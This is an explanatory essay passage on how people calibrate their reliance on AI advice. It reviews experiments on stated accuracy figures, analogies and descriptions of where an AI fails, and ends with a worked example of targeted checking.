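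The outputs have to be selected at random, because if the expert checked only those the user had complained about, the errors the user missed would stay hidden. Expert time is also expensive, and the feedback comes too late to prevent the errors it reports. The nearest evidence comes from the phishing experiments and from Jones and colleagues' adviser experiments, where feedback improved reliance. But people in those experiments learned the answer immediately, and a report that arrives a week later may have less effect.

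### Explaining the accuracy figure with an analogy

A company could instead try to improve the description. People may ignore an accuracy figure because they don't fully understand it, and an analogy might help. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people. For each of ten loan applications, participants decided whether to approve it, saw an AI's advice and could then change their decision. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

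One group saw only the AI's advice. Another also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read that figure with a comparison, for example that the AI was right about as often as a five-day weather forecast, or about as often as French trains arrive on time.

The analogies had a limited effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, and no significant effect on how often they followed it, even among people who were less comfortable with numbers. The effect on how often people followed the AI was also not significant in a second study, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several domains.

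He and colleagues suggest that participants understood the figure well enough but overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice got only 43% of the decisions right, worse than tossing a coin, so most people would have gained by following a 75% accurate AI. This explanation fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people who were more confident in their own forecasts were less likely to choose a model's. For the loan task it is still a guess, which researchers could test directly by telling some participants how well they had done on their own.

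Another possible reason is that 75% was close to what people already assumed. In Yin and colleagues' dating experiments, reading a figure of 60% or 70% made no difference compared with reading no figure. An analogy that clarifies an unsurprising figure gives people little reason to change what they do. It might have a larger effect if the figure were 98%.

However, analogies for small probabilities can make risks seem smaller without helping people tell them apart. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Barilli and colleagues in which people rated medical risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were 3.5 and 3.1 without analogies, and 2.5 and 2.1 with them. Similar analogies could make users of an AI less worried about its errors without helping them tell a 1% error rate from a 0.1% one.

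### Describing where the AI fails

An analogy restates an error rate, while a behavior description adds information about which cases the AI gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Participants worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its behavior.

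Each person classified 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 3 of the 10 from two difficult groups, such as similar-looking woodpeckers. For those 10 cases, the third set of participants read a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone. They did not on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. The AI without descriptions brought no significant overall improvement in any task. However, when the two AI groups were compared directly, people with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

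The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers, one of the two difficult groups of birds. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people with no AI, because they accepted wrong answers they could have corrected. The descriptions removed this disadvantage.

In the fake review task, the descriptions didn't detectably improve participants' answers on the reviews they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong. Yet there were only two possible answers, so anyone who reversed the AI's verdict whenever it was less than 50% accurate would have got 7 of the 10 difficult reviews right. With the 19 ordinary ones, that makes 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants with descriptions averaged less than 73%, the score they would have got by accepting every AI answer. Most people evidently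 don't know how to use accurate information about where an AI fails, and telling them "the opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this" might have worked better.

Some people may have learned to use the descriptions with practice. In an exploratory analysis, the accuracy of people with descriptions rose by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or about 18 points over the whole task. They rated their trust in the AI and its helpfulness no differently from people without descriptions.

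The experiment also faced the trade-off between frequency and variety. All participants with an AI read that it was 90% accurate, but it got 22 of the 30 cases right, or 73%. Cabrera and colleagues explain that the task would have been too long if the AI had actually been 90% accurate. With the same ten difficult cases and 95% accuracy on the others, the task would have needed 130 cases.

A behavior description avoids this problem because it can state the error rate for a difficult group without showing anyone an example. Suppose an AI errs on 2% of documents overall, but one document in ten is a poor scan, and the AI errs on 15% of those. Out of 1,000 documents, it makes 15 errors on the 100 poor scans and 5 on the other 900. A user who knows this can limit their checks to the poor scans.

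| What the user checks | Minutes lost if an error wastes 30 | Minutes lost if an error wastes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 2,000 |
| Every document | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the scans | 250 | 600 |

Checking only the scans is best in both cases, although the overall error rate is still 2%. A user who knows only that rate can't tell that she should check the scans, however well she understands it. She could learn this from experience, but her first 100 uses would include only about 1.5 errors on scans, too few to reveal the pattern. The developer needs data too, since testing 1,000 documents produces only 20 errors, and someone has to notice that most came from scans.
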